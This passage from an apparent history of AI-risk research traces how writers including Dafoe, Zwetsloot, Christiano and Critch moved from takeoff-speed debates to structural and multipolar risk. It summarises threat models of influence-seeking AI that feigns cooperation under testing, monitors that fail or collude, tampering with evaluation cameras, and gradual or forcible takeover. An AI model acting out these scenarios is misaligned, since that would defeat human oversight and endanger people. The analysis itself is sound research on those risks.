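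Dafoe cited Yudkowsky and Bostrom in support of the idea of rapid general progress in AI, and Hanson, AI Impacts and Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) against it. He noted that technological progress tends to be gradual, uneven and spread across many places, which supports the sceptics, but he didn't take a side. He also described conditions under which some of his other topics would matter less.

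| Topic | When it matters less |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of AI will arrive, and in what order | If progress is rapid and broad |
| Effects on domestic politics and public opinion | If AGI arrives within about ten years |
| Trade, industrial policy and dominant companies | Once AI gives a strategic military advantage |
| Countries competing to cut taxes and welfare | If other kinds of transformative AI arrive within a few decades |
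| Races between developers or states | No such condition |

Takeoff speed affects only the work on kinds and sequences of AI. The other conditions concern how soon advanced AI arrives and whether armies can use it. A researcher who stopped expecting a sudden jump would have had a new reason to map those sequences, much as the takeoff explanation predicts. But Dafoe thought international security might be the most important part of AI politics, and his questions about races don't depend on gradual progress. He defined a technology race by the large gains from leading, which tempt competitors to be less careful, and a fast takeoff would make those gains larger.

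His possible remedies ranged from an international agency that would set safety standards to one that would control the technology itself, like the atomic authority that American officials proposed after the Second World War. He thought several cooperating powers might keep the world safe, but that doing so might require concentrating authority. This was a more tentative version of the case Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made for a singleton.

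The idea of structural risk appears in a short passage on safety. Dafoe distinguished "AI accident risks", which come from a particular system that someone designed, from "AI systemic risks", which emerge among many competing and cooperating agents. He called the systemic view relatively neglected. His example was that AI could change the strategic balance between nuclear powers before they had time to develop new norms and institutions, which would raise the risk of unintended war. He cited a December 2017 working paper and a 2018 RAND Corporation report, both about nuclear stability rather than AI takeoff. Both are later than his first draft, so he must have added at least the citations during the revision.

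The agenda also draws substantially on older work on superintelligence. Dafoe thanked Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shulman and Grace, among many others. He recommended four chapters of *Superintelligence* as an overview of the field, including the one on multipolar scenarios that Everitt and colleagues had left out three months earlier. His *GovAI Annual Report 2018* described AI governance as a field in its infancy, but some of its founding questions came from this earlier work.

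### Accidents, misuse and structure

Six months later, Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, a doctoral student in political science, gave the idea its current name, structural risk. Their article appeared on 11 February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, began with the usual division of AI risks into misuse, such as making fake videos for political disruption, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and crashing. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where a person behaved badly or a system behaved unexpectedly. The natural remedies are then to restrict access, punish the culprit or train better engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the chain of causes was often much longer, with more places to intervene.

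They used the First World War as an example. On one prominent interpretation, European railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to either mobilise quickly and completely or not mobilise at all. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. But if the interpretation is right, a technology contributed to a catastrophe while working as its designers intended, and without anyone misusing it.

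Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed classifying a risk by imagining that one person or organisation had behaved differently. If the risk would fall substantially, "misuse" or "accident" describes it well. If someone else in the same position would probably have done much the same thing, the cause lies in the situation.

They then asked how AI changes the situations in which people make decisions. Their main example was nuclear deterrence, which data processing can threaten by finding hidden launchers. A state that fears losing its weapons is under pressure to use them early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself.

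A rough calculation shows how gradual improvements could have an abrupt effect. Suppose a state has 20 hidden launchers, and its rival has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.999% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 18% |

Real launchers aren't independent, and a single survivor might not be enough to deter an attack. Still, the rival's tracking can improve for years with little effect on deterrence, then undermine it with the last few percentage points of improvement. This can happen without a jump in AI capability, AI with its own goals, or autonomous weapons.

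Zwetsloot and Dafoe also asked how existing incentives shape the way people build and use AI. Early commentary on the Uber crash blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to prevent the crash if its brake had not been disabled. The engineers were worried about competitors and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

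The problem is harder between countries, because no authority can impose a common safety rule. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. They wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists working on AI policy, and governments to start building shared norms while the stakes were still low. They cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as precedents for cooperation.

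The article doesn't mention takeoff speed, superintelligence or Christiano. The closest it comes is a question about whether a technology makes competition more like a winner-takes-all contest. Dafoe knew about the takeoff debate, since he had cited both sides of it six months earlier, and he and Zwetsloot thanked OpenAI, where Christiano worked, for its support. They may have left the subject out because Lawfare's readers deal with current policy, so the omission doesn't show what had influenced them privately. Stronger evidence against the takeoff explanation is that their argument doesn't need a view on takeoff.

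Most of the argument would still hold if takeoff were fast. The nuclear danger could arise from ordinary improvements in surveillance years before anyone built AGI. Fear of a rival's sudden breakthrough could increase that danger by giving a state a reason to attack before the rival finished. Slower effects, such as the growth of monopolies or the loss of privacy, would have less time to develop if one project took over the world within weeks.

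### Getting what you can measure

On 17 March 2019, five weeks after the Lawfare article, Christiano published *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). He thought the usual image of catastrophe, in which one powerful AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage, was probably wrong. He described two other ways things could go badly if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want.

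Part I begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Persuading a voter is easier than helping him work out which candidate would make society better, because a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Machine learning makes this kind of trial and error much more powerful, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure.

Christiano mentioned reported crime as an example. Imagine a city with 1,000 burglaries a year, of which victims report 600. One policy prevents 100 burglaries, which would cut reports to 540 if victims still report 60%. Another prevents none but makes complaining so unpleasant that victims report only 40%, which cuts reports to 400. A system that tries policies and keeps whichever gives the fewest reports will choose the second. In Christiano's story, law enforcement eventually creates a false sense of security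 by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens.

At first, people notice such problems and improve their measurements. As society becomes more complicated, improving the measurements also becomes too hard for unaided humans, so they hand that job to systems that again pursue something measurable. Companies manipulate customers and capture regulators for profit. Shareholders try to use their wealth for some purpose, but advisers trick them into believing they have succeeded. Some states try to slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily.

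In Christiano's scenario, humans gradually lose the ability to steer society, an ending he called "going out with a whimper". There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a while, and educated observers can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' goals are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

One commenter, Tobias Baumann, objected that organisations already pursue easy targets, and that a truly general intelligence should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals as well. Christiano answered that he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with machine learning as people practise it, not a necessary feature of AI. Rohin Shah expected people to avoid much of Part I by default, because more capable AI could also improve human reasoning. These objections seem fair, and they make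 Part I look more like a tendency people could resist than an inevitable outcome.

### Influence-seeking systems

Part II describes how training might accidentally produce a system that seeks influence for its own sake. Developers search through a huge number of possible AI behaviours and keep those that score well. An influence-seeking system that understands its situation would also score well, because doing so would lead developers to deploy it and give it more responsibility.

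Testing may not remove influence-seeking behavior. If developers give more influence to systems that seem cooperative, an influence-seeking system has an incentive to seem cooperative. People might build automated monitors to catch this behavior, but some monitors trained with machine learning may also seek influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that they would arise by default.

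He imagined an automated company that provides useful services for years, then disappears with the money. Early failures like this would be small enough to fix. Later, AI would run so much of the economy, the police and the armed forces that people couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might start the collapse. At that point the influence-seeking systems would gain more by taking control than by continuing to cooperate. He called this "going out with a bang", though it could also happen quietly, for example if a general gave an order and the automated forces ignored it.

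Richard Ngo questioned whether many separate systems would turn on humans together. Those with the most influence would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they might police one another. He pointed out that all the world's leaders could in principle launch coups on the same day, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that such failures needn't require much coordination, and gave the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. About a year later he reread the post, found it too vague about what the systems would actually do, and lowered his estimate of how likely the scenario was.

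### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, one of the researchers behind the 2013 race model, objected instead to Christiano's wording, which he thought systematically misled readers into believing that the scenarios involved no robot armies. A Vox article on the post had described Part I as a future in which humans become irrelevant and had taken "influence" in Part II to mean skill at persuading people. Shulman said that systems which seek power and resources would eventually control or create military force, and that humanity couldn't fight back even if it united. He thought readers needed to know this outcome as well as how the scenarios began.

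Christiano agreed that Vox had misunderstood Part II, and said that by influence he meant things like control of the military. He thought AI would probably take control before it could defeat a united humanity in open war, since there would be easier ways to win, so stressing robot armies might also give the wrong impression. But he accepted that he had described the end state badly and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

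Christiano defended the quieter tone of Part I, arguing that developers could probably train AI not to kill people, for instance by having it choose actions whose results look acceptable on video. Shulman reminded him of his earlier warning that such an AI might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that even in cases where people fail, he expected them to solve enough of the problem to avoid anything so blatant for some time.

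He also conceded that a forcible takeover would follow the gradual loss of control quite soon, perhaps after about a year, because he expected AI to become capable of causing a catastrophe only shortly before a period of explosive progress. If an AI civilisation had enclosed the sun in solar panels by 2050, he remarked, it wasn't clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He had concentrated on the gradual stage because it was the last chance to change the outcome.

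The post departs less from the older scenarios than its first lines suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments that Part II closely follows Bostrom's takeover story. Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong user who nominated the post for the site's review of 2019, described it as the "treacherous turn" happening piecemeal across society instead of inside a single superintelligence.

### Misalignment across many systems

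In *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the usual image of catastrophe, because companies and governments would have less time to put AI to wide use. But he thought the basic problems would be essentially the same, "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world". His technical argument would therefore still apply under a fast takeoff, without most of the story about police forces, companies and legislatures.

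Considering two hypothetical cases helps to separate Christiano's argument from the one about structural risk. If every AI reliably did what its operators wanted, the nuclear danger that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described would remain, because militaries want to find enemy launchers. Nearly all of the danger in Part II would disappear, since it depends on AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The danger in Part I would shrink, though companies might still use obedient AI to pursue profit at the public's expense. If instead one careful developer had all the world's AI and faced no rivals, the nuclear danger would disappear, but both of Christiano's problems would remain inside the lab.

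*What failure looks like* is mostly about misalignment spread over many systems. Some of the causes it describes are structural. Competition contributes, chiefly by punishing any state that slows down, and existing institutions already reward whatever is easy to measure. But when Wei Dai listed alternative scenarios, Christiano replied that several were different problems from the one he meant to explain, failure to solve intent alignment. He later described the catastrophic versions of Part I as a subset of misaligned power-seeking, or a way of framing it.

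Adamczewski, writing at about the same time, said that Christiano's position dropped the assumption of discontinuous takeoff but kept the concern about misalignment. On that reading, the new view of takeoff led to a discussion of misalignment, an old subject, under continuous takeoff. This classification is more accurate than counting the post as a structural publication and crediting it to the change in takeoff views, though it is easy to do so.

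The dates of "Takeoff speeds" and *What failure looks like* matter little, because Christiano wrote both and they appeared less than thirteen months apart. His thinking was also older than either text. In 2014, his "Three impacts of machine intelligence" had already described human values losing ground to the goals of many machines. Davis traced Part I of *What failure looks like* back further, to a 2013 essay in which Christiano considered the same kind of AI-driven economy and was more hopeful about it. Christiano acknowledged in *What failure looks like* that "None of the concerns in this post are novel". The only other researcher he names in it is Wei Dai, whom he thanked for help with an example, and one reviewer complained about the lack of links to earlier work.

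The post may have mattered more to its readers. Davis valued it for showing how the danger could develop in a soft takeoff, and another reviewer had seen people recommend it as better than the old stories about a runaway AI. It gave people who no longer believed in fast local takeoff a reason to keep worrying about alignment, rather than a reason to study war or competition.

Robin Hanson had argued for gradual, widely shared innovation for years, but he was also unconvinced by Christiano's scenario. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, after recalling his old debate with Yudkowsky, he interpreted it as a claim about agency rents, the extra benefits that agents such as managers or lawyers can keep because their employers can't fully supervise them. He doubted that more capable AI would increase these rents so much that humans ended up far worse off. Christiano later said that his scenario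 didn't require extremely high rents.

### Three perspectives in 2020

In September 2020, Dafoe described three perspectives on AI to explain how he saw the relation between these kinds of work. The superintelligence perspective concerns an AI far more capable than any human, and he thought it most useful for scenarios with a fast takeoff. The ecology perspective concerns many different interacting systems, as in Hanson's economy of brain emulations or the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal that AI will consist of many specialised services. In the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, which can transform economies and armies without any especially powerful individual system.

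Dafoe associated structural risk mainly with the last two. His example was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, faster offensive warfare and climate change, though it would be hard to blame any one person or group for these effects. He also linked his worry about values eroding under competition to Bostrom's 2004 paper, Hanson's work and the "greedy patterns" in *What failure looks like*, so by then he saw these authors as describing a common problem.

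He thought that people who expected rapid self-improvement to give one machine a decisive strategic advantage, especially soon, should concentrate on the groups most likely to build it. Those who saw more danger in an ecology of systems or in general economic change needed to work on a broader range of problems, with help from social scientists and policymakers. He did the most to establish structural risk as a topic, and his reasoning here is close to the reasoning behind the takeoff explanation.

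Dafoe considered all three perspectives useful and compatible, and he didn't say that he had moved from one to another. He recommended a broad range of research because he was very uncertain which dangers would matter most. He discussed races between developers under all three perspectives, including the superintelligence perspective.

People worried about existential risk often gave priority to superintelligence, and he thought this was probably because the superintelligence perspective best describes new and concrete ways for humans to lose all power, with an obvious cause close to the harm. That preference for a clear, direct danger could have kept even researchers who were unsure about takeoff focused on single systems.

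## ARCHES and robust agent-agnostic processes, 2020–2021

Three months before Dafoe described his three perspectives, two technical researchers, Andrew Critch and David Krueger, also argued for looking beyond single systems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Krueger at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. They wrote for people who build AI, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe had hoped to bring social scientists and historians into AI policy. Critch and Krueger's reasons therefore bear more directly on the takeoff explanation, which is mainly about technical work.

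### Prepotent AI and four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger avoided relying on the idea of superintelligence, because they thought an AI could threaten humanity without being better than people at nearly everything. They called an AI "prepotent" if deploying it would have two effects:

- It would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
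- Humans would be unable to stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should.

An AI might become prepotent by outperforming the world's scientists and engineers combined, by copying itself faster than people could respond, or by persuading nations to give up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger compared the self-copying AI to a virus, which can kill a much more complex animal because it only has to get past the immune system.

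A prepotent AI could be deadly without being hostile. Humans need oxygen, water, food, and a narrow range of temperatures and air pressures, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. Each way of making the planet uninhabitable may be unlikely, but there are many of them. For illustration, if a global change had a 5% chance of violating each of 50 conditions for human survival, independently of the others, it would have a 92% chance of violating at least one. Critch and Krueger concluded that prepotent AI would probably be fatal unless people worked hard to make it safe.

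ARCHES defined an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate. A thousand competing programs could therefore be prepotent together even if none was dangerous alone. Because the definition covers both a single runaway AI and an economy full of ordinary ones, readers can take the danger seriously without first deciding which is more likely.

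Critch and Krueger then sorted research by the number of people delegating tasks and the number of AI systems they delegate to. An institution counts as one person if it is united enough for an AI to treat it that way.

| Kind of delegation | People | AI systems | Example of a research problem | Directions listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One | One | Getting an AI to accept correction or shutdown | 12 |
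| Single/multi | One | Several | Understanding the messages that AIs send one another | 8 |
| Multi/single | Several | One | Letting a committee discuss an AI without the AI finding out what its members said | 5 |
| Multi/multi | Several | Several | Getting self-driving cars to serve their own passengers without jointly causing traffic jams | 4 |

Single/single delegation is roughly what most researchers meant by alignment. It accounts for 12 of the 29 research directions, even though Critch and Krueger wanted more attention to the other kinds of delegation. This is partly because they listed any direction that would help with several kinds under the simplest one. They also found it harder to say what researchers should do about the other kinds. On controlling several AIs for one person, they could describe problems but offered no research direction. For example, a shutdown procedure that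 is safe for one machine may be dangerous when every machine follows it at once, just as a hospital can cope if one doctor stays home sick but not if they all do.

### From one user and one system to many

Critch and Krueger expected that a working single/single arrangement wouldn't stay that way for long. They described four routes out of it:

- Outsiders try to own the system or share control of it, because it can have such large effects.
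- Its creators start to disagree about how to use it, perhaps because they never settled the matter while success seemed doubtful.
- The creators copy the system and sell the copies.
- Other research groups see what it can do and build their own.

The first two routes add people and the last two add AI systems. Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis" is that incentives to follow such routes will probably exist soon after one person or institution can delegate effectively to one powerful AI. They didn't try to prove that these incentives would prevail.

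The thesis states no assumption about takeoff speed, but its "soon after" partly depends on one. Selling copies and building rival systems take time. If the first powerful AI could take over the world within days, its creators might never sell a copy and their rivals might never finish. The other two routes are less sensitive to speed, since the creators could fall out with each other, or a government could seize the laboratory, within a day. Someone who expected a fast local takeoff could therefore accept half of the thesis. They would have reason to study how several people can share control of one AI, but much less reason to study a world with many AIs.

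Critch and Krueger thought it wise to study these technical problems before the world needed the answers. On an optimistic view, people with well-behaved AI could coordinate by ordinary political means, as governments did with the Montreal Protocol. But that agreement came 14 years after scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer, which would be too late in a five-year takeoff. On a pessimistic view, AIs could interact too quickly for human judgement to keep up, as on 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms produced one of the most dramatic crashes in the history of financial markets. Critch and Krueger didn't predict which view would prove right.

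ARCHES also argues that progress on single/single delegation could do harm. Developers who learn to build AIs that reliably serve their owners will be more willing to release them. Many owners will then have powerful systems whose effects on one another nobody has studied. This argument is a reason to start work on many-actor problems early, whether AI advances smoothly or in jumps.

Critch and Krueger's concern about many actors covered sudden change as well as gradual change. In one example, they asked readers to imagine that within ten years, half of all humans could think a thousand times faster. The result might be rapid progress in science and diplomacy, or rapid pollution and a rush to seize power. In another, Group A runs an automated system for developing machine-learning software that lacks one key ability, and Group B publishes an open-source algorithm that supplies it. Group A's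 system finds the algorithm and becomes prepotent, although neither group built anything prepotent on its own.

ARCHES also suggested that the number of powerful AIs might be partly a matter of choice. If research showed that relationships among such AIs were too complicated to make safe, researchers could advise the world to build at most one, or none. If the relationships looked manageable, the systems might keep one another in check. Research on multiple systems could therefore help people decide whether to build more than one, whereas in the takeoff explanation, researchers first predict whether there will be one powerful system and then choose their topics accordingly.

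### An economy that no longer needs people

The scenario in ARCHES closest to Critch's later work starts with the familiar worry that AI will gradually take people's jobs. Critch and Krueger thought that many people would find an economy run mostly by machines bleak, but that it wouldn't yet threaten human survival. That danger arises if autonomous corporations also outcompete and replace human institutions.

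Idealistic people might set up the first such corporations to make finance or manufacturing more efficient and transparent. Later ones might run mines, oil wells and forests, and supply raw materials to the others. At some point a group of these corporations might be able to sustain and expand an economy with no human involvement. People would then have nothing the corporations needed, so they could no longer use trade to influence the corporations.

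Such an economy could be prepotent as a whole. Its pollution and use of resources would endanger humans unless the leading corporations agreed to provide something like welfare payments and environmental protection. The corporations would need a reason to do so that didn't depend on what humans produce. Since no single person or company would have deployed the economy, nobody would have been responsible for making it safe.

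ARCHES used the word "take-off" only in this passage, to mean the growth of a self-sustaining, fully mechanised economy. Critch and Krueger described job losses as gradual but didn't argue that AI progress would be gradual too, and the rest of the story could happen quickly or slowly.

### A simpler reason for studying one system

Critch and Krueger agreed that most technical work on catastrophic AI risk had dealt with single/single delegation. Human extinction caused by AI could easily be described as a failure to do what humans wanted, and getting an AI to do what even one person wants is still difficult in many areas. They suggested that researchers might therefore have started with the case that was easier to think about and already hard enough.

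Someone who fully expected a world of many AIs could have made the same choice. Critch and Krueger introduced the idea with "perhaps" and offered no evidence about researchers' motives, so it is, much like the takeoff explanation, a plausible guess about what those researchers were thinking. It fits well with the 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues, who listed mostly single-system problems while remaining uncertain about takeoff.

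They did provide evidence of the gap by comparing their work with five technical agendas published between 2014 and 2018. Four didn't directly address AI that serves several stakeholders. The fifth, a 2015 list of priorities by Stuart Russell and colleagues, touched on the subject in its section on law and ethics. Critch had co-written one of the four, a 2016 agenda on aligning advanced machine-learning systems.

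Critch had also begun to work on AI that serves several stakeholders before the takeoff essays came out. The essays may have encouraged him to do more, but they can't have started his interest in the subject, because ARCHES cites a 2017 paper he wrote with Russell on how one AI can follow a plan that several people accept, even when they disagree about the facts.

ARCHES cites neither of the 2018 takeoff essays, nor Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article on structural risk. It does cite three pieces that Christiano wrote or co-wrote, but these date from 2016 and 2017 and concern accidents in machine learning and ways of training and supervising AI. Critch and Krueger listed several debates they had deliberately avoided, such as what counts as a human, but takeoff wasn't among them. They must have known about the takeoff debate, since Critch thanked Christiano, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and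 Ord, among others, for conversations about AI risk that each lasted at least three hours, and Dafoe and Ngo commented on the text.

This is good evidence that the agenda didn't use gradual takeoff as a premise. It is much weaker evidence that the change of view had no influence, because authors don't mention everything that influenced them. The references also omit Alexander's "Ascended economy?", which describes an economy much like the one in the displacement scenario. Nine months later Critch named both that essay and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article as earlier examples of the kind of thinking he wanted to encourage. He may have read them in between or known them all along.

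A change of view can also affect what people publish by changing what their readers believe. A reader who was certain that one AI would soon control everything would have seen little point in multi/multi research. If fewer readers thought so by 2020, an agenda like this one was more likely to be taken seriously, and there was no reason to cite the cause. A reference list could not confirm or rule out this influence. Better evidence would be an earlier proposal for similar work that reviewers or funders had rejected because they expected a single AI to take control.

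### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

In November 2020 Critch rated AI research areas by usefulness, neglect and other criteria, and argued for more work on settings with many people and many AIs. On 31 March 2021 he first described how a failure in such a setting could lead to extinction, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which opens with a table of its stories.

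| | One dominant power | Several powers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Not covered | Part 1 of the post |
| Fast takeoff | Not covered | Part 2 of the post |

Critch asked readers to concentrate on processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps, rather than on how fast the technology takes off. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is at the front chooses the path, and people can change places without changing the destination. If you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else.

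Critch thought some routes to extinction might work in the same way. Aligning or shutting down one AI or one company might not be enough to stop them, and might even be harder than changing the structure around it. He believed this was true in both slow and fast takeoffs, because such processes depend on how agents interact and can arise at any speed. He therefore saw the task as one of mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce a good overall result.

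In his main story, the "Production Web", researchers publish an algorithm that lets software take over most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and other industries start trading mainly with one another, and within a few years most of them have no human workers. Their software is supposed to increase production, but its real objectives are encoded in large networks of numbers that nobody understands.

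People get plenty of cheap goods, so they struggle to prove in court that the companies are harming them. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

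Critch told the story four times with different details:

| Version | What happens differently |
|---|---|
| 1a | Software replaces managers first and engineers later. Banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies. |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers first and managers later. |
| 1c | Banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or decline. |
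| 1d | Autonomous organisations that trade in a new digital currency transform the economy in about a year. |

A control loop, in Critch's sense, is feedback that corrects departures from a path, as a thermostat does when a room gets cold. In the Production Web, competition provides this feedback. A firm that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human oversight loses firms to one that relaxes it. Critch argued that someone who notices such a loop can predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing which jobs will go first.

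He described two ways to explain the resulting extinction. One can blame the combined behaviour of many agents and try to make every AI strongly prefer to keep humans alive and in control. Or one can blame the pressure to produce, and try to reduce it or give companies better ways to cooperate. He considered both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

The four versions explain the idea well, but they aren't evidence that real economies behave this way, since Critch wrote all the endings. In version 1c, for example, governments could instead have agreed on common rules before the race to relax them began. Critch didn't explain why he expected the loop to beat such efforts until Christiano challenged him.

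### Flash wars and flash economies

Part 2 of the post deals with fast takeoffs. In the "flash war", two hostile countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each system retaliates automatically. One malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In the other version, humans make the final decision, but their governments have publicly ordered them to retaliate if the system reports an attack. The system reports one by mistake and they obey, so having people in the loop doesn't prevent the war.

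Critch accepted that one could call this an accident, and that better detectors would make it less likely. But the countries' policy of answering threats with threats is also a cause. If each country's detector has a 1% chance every year of raising a false alarm that leads to war, the chance of war over 30 years is about 45%. A tenfold improvement in both detectors would cut it to about 6%, and so would a hotline that stopped nine out of ten false alarms from causing a war. Engineers and diplomats can each reduce the risk without the other's help, which is why Critch thought that "accident" and "structural risk" could describe the same event.

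War could also destroy humanity slowly. Each side might reluctantly build more and more robots to hunt the other's citizens until nobody was left. Critch thought a slow war would give peacemakers more chances to intervene, so a fast one might be more likely to end in extinction.

In the "flash economy", version 1d of the Production Web, a fictional company launches a digital currency and releases free bargaining software to encourage its use. Developers use the software to build autonomous organisations that arrange deals between businesses for a share of the profits. Five of these organisations exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they do business with almost every major company. One builds free homes on a huge scale, which makes the public grateful and regulators hesitant. Early in the second year, three of them start covering the planet with factories that build more factories.

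One of the three expands faster than the others, but they avoid a conflict by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. Several powers can survive in the story only through some arrangement like this. Critch assumes that each factory produces five more every day until its resources run out, so an organisation that starts one day before an otherwise identical rival would have five or six times as many factories. With a lead that large, it might do better to crush its rivals than to make a deal, and Critch didn't explain why it would choose the deal.

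He took no position on how fast such an economy could grow, and he accepted that a singleton could also build self-copying factories. He found it particularly plausible that several agents would be trading or fighting however fast growth was, and he thought competition might make such factories more likely. His table separates speed from the number of powers but doesn't estimate how likely each combination is. Someone who expected one project to outpace all its rivals could accept the logic of the fast stories and still think them too unlikely to work on.

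Critch also had a practical reason for including the fast-takeoff stories. In a fast takeoff, machines make a larger share of the decisions, so a computer scientist can describe more of what happens in precise technical terms. He thought some AI researchers might do best to solve the problems in the fast stories first, then see what changes when slower humans carry out some of the steps. If the takeoff explanation is right, technical researchers should turn to many-actor problems as they stop expecting a fast takeoff, but Critch gave them a reason to prefer the fast version of those problems.

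### Credited predecessors and missing colleagues

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch listed earlier work that had treated AI risk as a product of such processes. The list included the race model, the essays from 2014 to 2017, work by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and the displacement scenario in ARCHES. It also included Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for a competitive market in AI regulation, which Critch saw as a process that could protect people. None of these works argues for gradual takeoff.

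Critch's list of predecessors includes a 2020 piece by Katja Grace, separate from her 2018 takeoff essay. In the part he quoted, a man called Bob gets a great business from an AI whose values then shape the future. This outcome requires both Bob's short-sightedness and the AI's misalignment, and it leaves the rest of the world worse off. The list omits Christiano's *What failure looks like*, although Critch's title seems to echo it. If it does, a search of his credited predecessors would miss this influence too.

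Critch sorted the post's stories by takeoff speed and included both fast and slow versions, but asked readers not to dwell on speed. He evidently expected them to think in those terms, and perhaps to dismiss the subject if it seemed to apply to only one kind of takeoff. Views on takeoff may therefore have affected how he presented the work, even though his argument didn't depend on them.

He also offered a new explanation for neglect. He said the researchers who thought technically about existential risk were almost entirely different people from those who thought technically about group processes. The second group was large and growing, and many of its members worked on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AIs learn in a shared environment and sometimes form alliances, overuse common resources or develop simple languages. But most of the attention to dangerous group processes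 had come from the humanities and social sciences. He welcomed the cooperative AI agenda, which Dafoe had recently written with DeepMind researchers, as an exception.

Critch's account is more specific than the suggestion in ARCHES that single systems are simpler to study, and it could be checked by comparing who publishes in the two fields. However, it describes the separation better than it explains it. Safety researchers in the 2000s could have recruited people who studied interacting agents, and the account is compatible with two possible reasons why they didn't. They may have expected a single AI, in which case takeoff views would be an earlier cause of the gap Critch noticed, or they may have found the single-system problem hard enough already.

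### Would companies with aligned AI still fail people?

Christiano replied in detail that the Production Web looked to him like a story about ordinary misalignment. He might have seemed likely to agree with the post, since he was the person most closely associated with gradual takeoff and had written about companies full of AI drifting away from human purposes as early as 2014. Another commenter had the same reaction as Christiano, saying that the management software evidently didn't serve its owners.

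Christiano asked why any company would aim to maximise production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. Competition would push it to produce and invest heavily, but that doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. Human firms already compete hard, and he thought most of what they make still serves human wants. An aligned chief executive could explain the danger to the board and ask for help. If food or oxygen ran short, aligned AIs would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories.

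He also considered the argument that companies that save everything will outgrow those that spend anything on people. He thought preserving human values would mean giving up very little, even over cosmological time. He thought competition was more likely to do harm through war or a race to claim resources in space, and that people who worried about it should discuss the treaties that humans or their AIs might negotiate.

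Critch agreed that the failure in his stories was a failure to bargain, and said he should have made this clearer. He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. An AI might follow its owners' wishes very closely but not perfectly, and small errors can accumulate. He gave the example of 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times, which is effectively zero. This illustrates the danger of many small errors but doesn't model companies, whose mistakes people can sometimes notice and correct.

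Critch illustrated the decision with a company whose automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board insists. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but a company that was the only one to keep them would fall behind. The boards fail to reach an agreement, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle. The company becomes less responsive to human values even though its AI has obeyed instructions throughout.

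Christiano and Critch were partly talking about different ways that serving humans could slow a company's growth. In an invented example, a company that reinvests everything grows by 30% a year. A rival that spends a hundredth of its growth on people grows by 29.7%, and after ten years the first company is only about 2% larger. But if regular meetings with humans halve the rival's growth to 15%, the first company ends up about 3.4 times as large. Christiano was right that providing for people can slow growth very little. Critch agreed about the long run, but thought that companies that ignored human values could gain a large advantage early in a takeoff with many actors. How much human oversight would slow a company is an empirical question, and neither of them could answer it in 2021.

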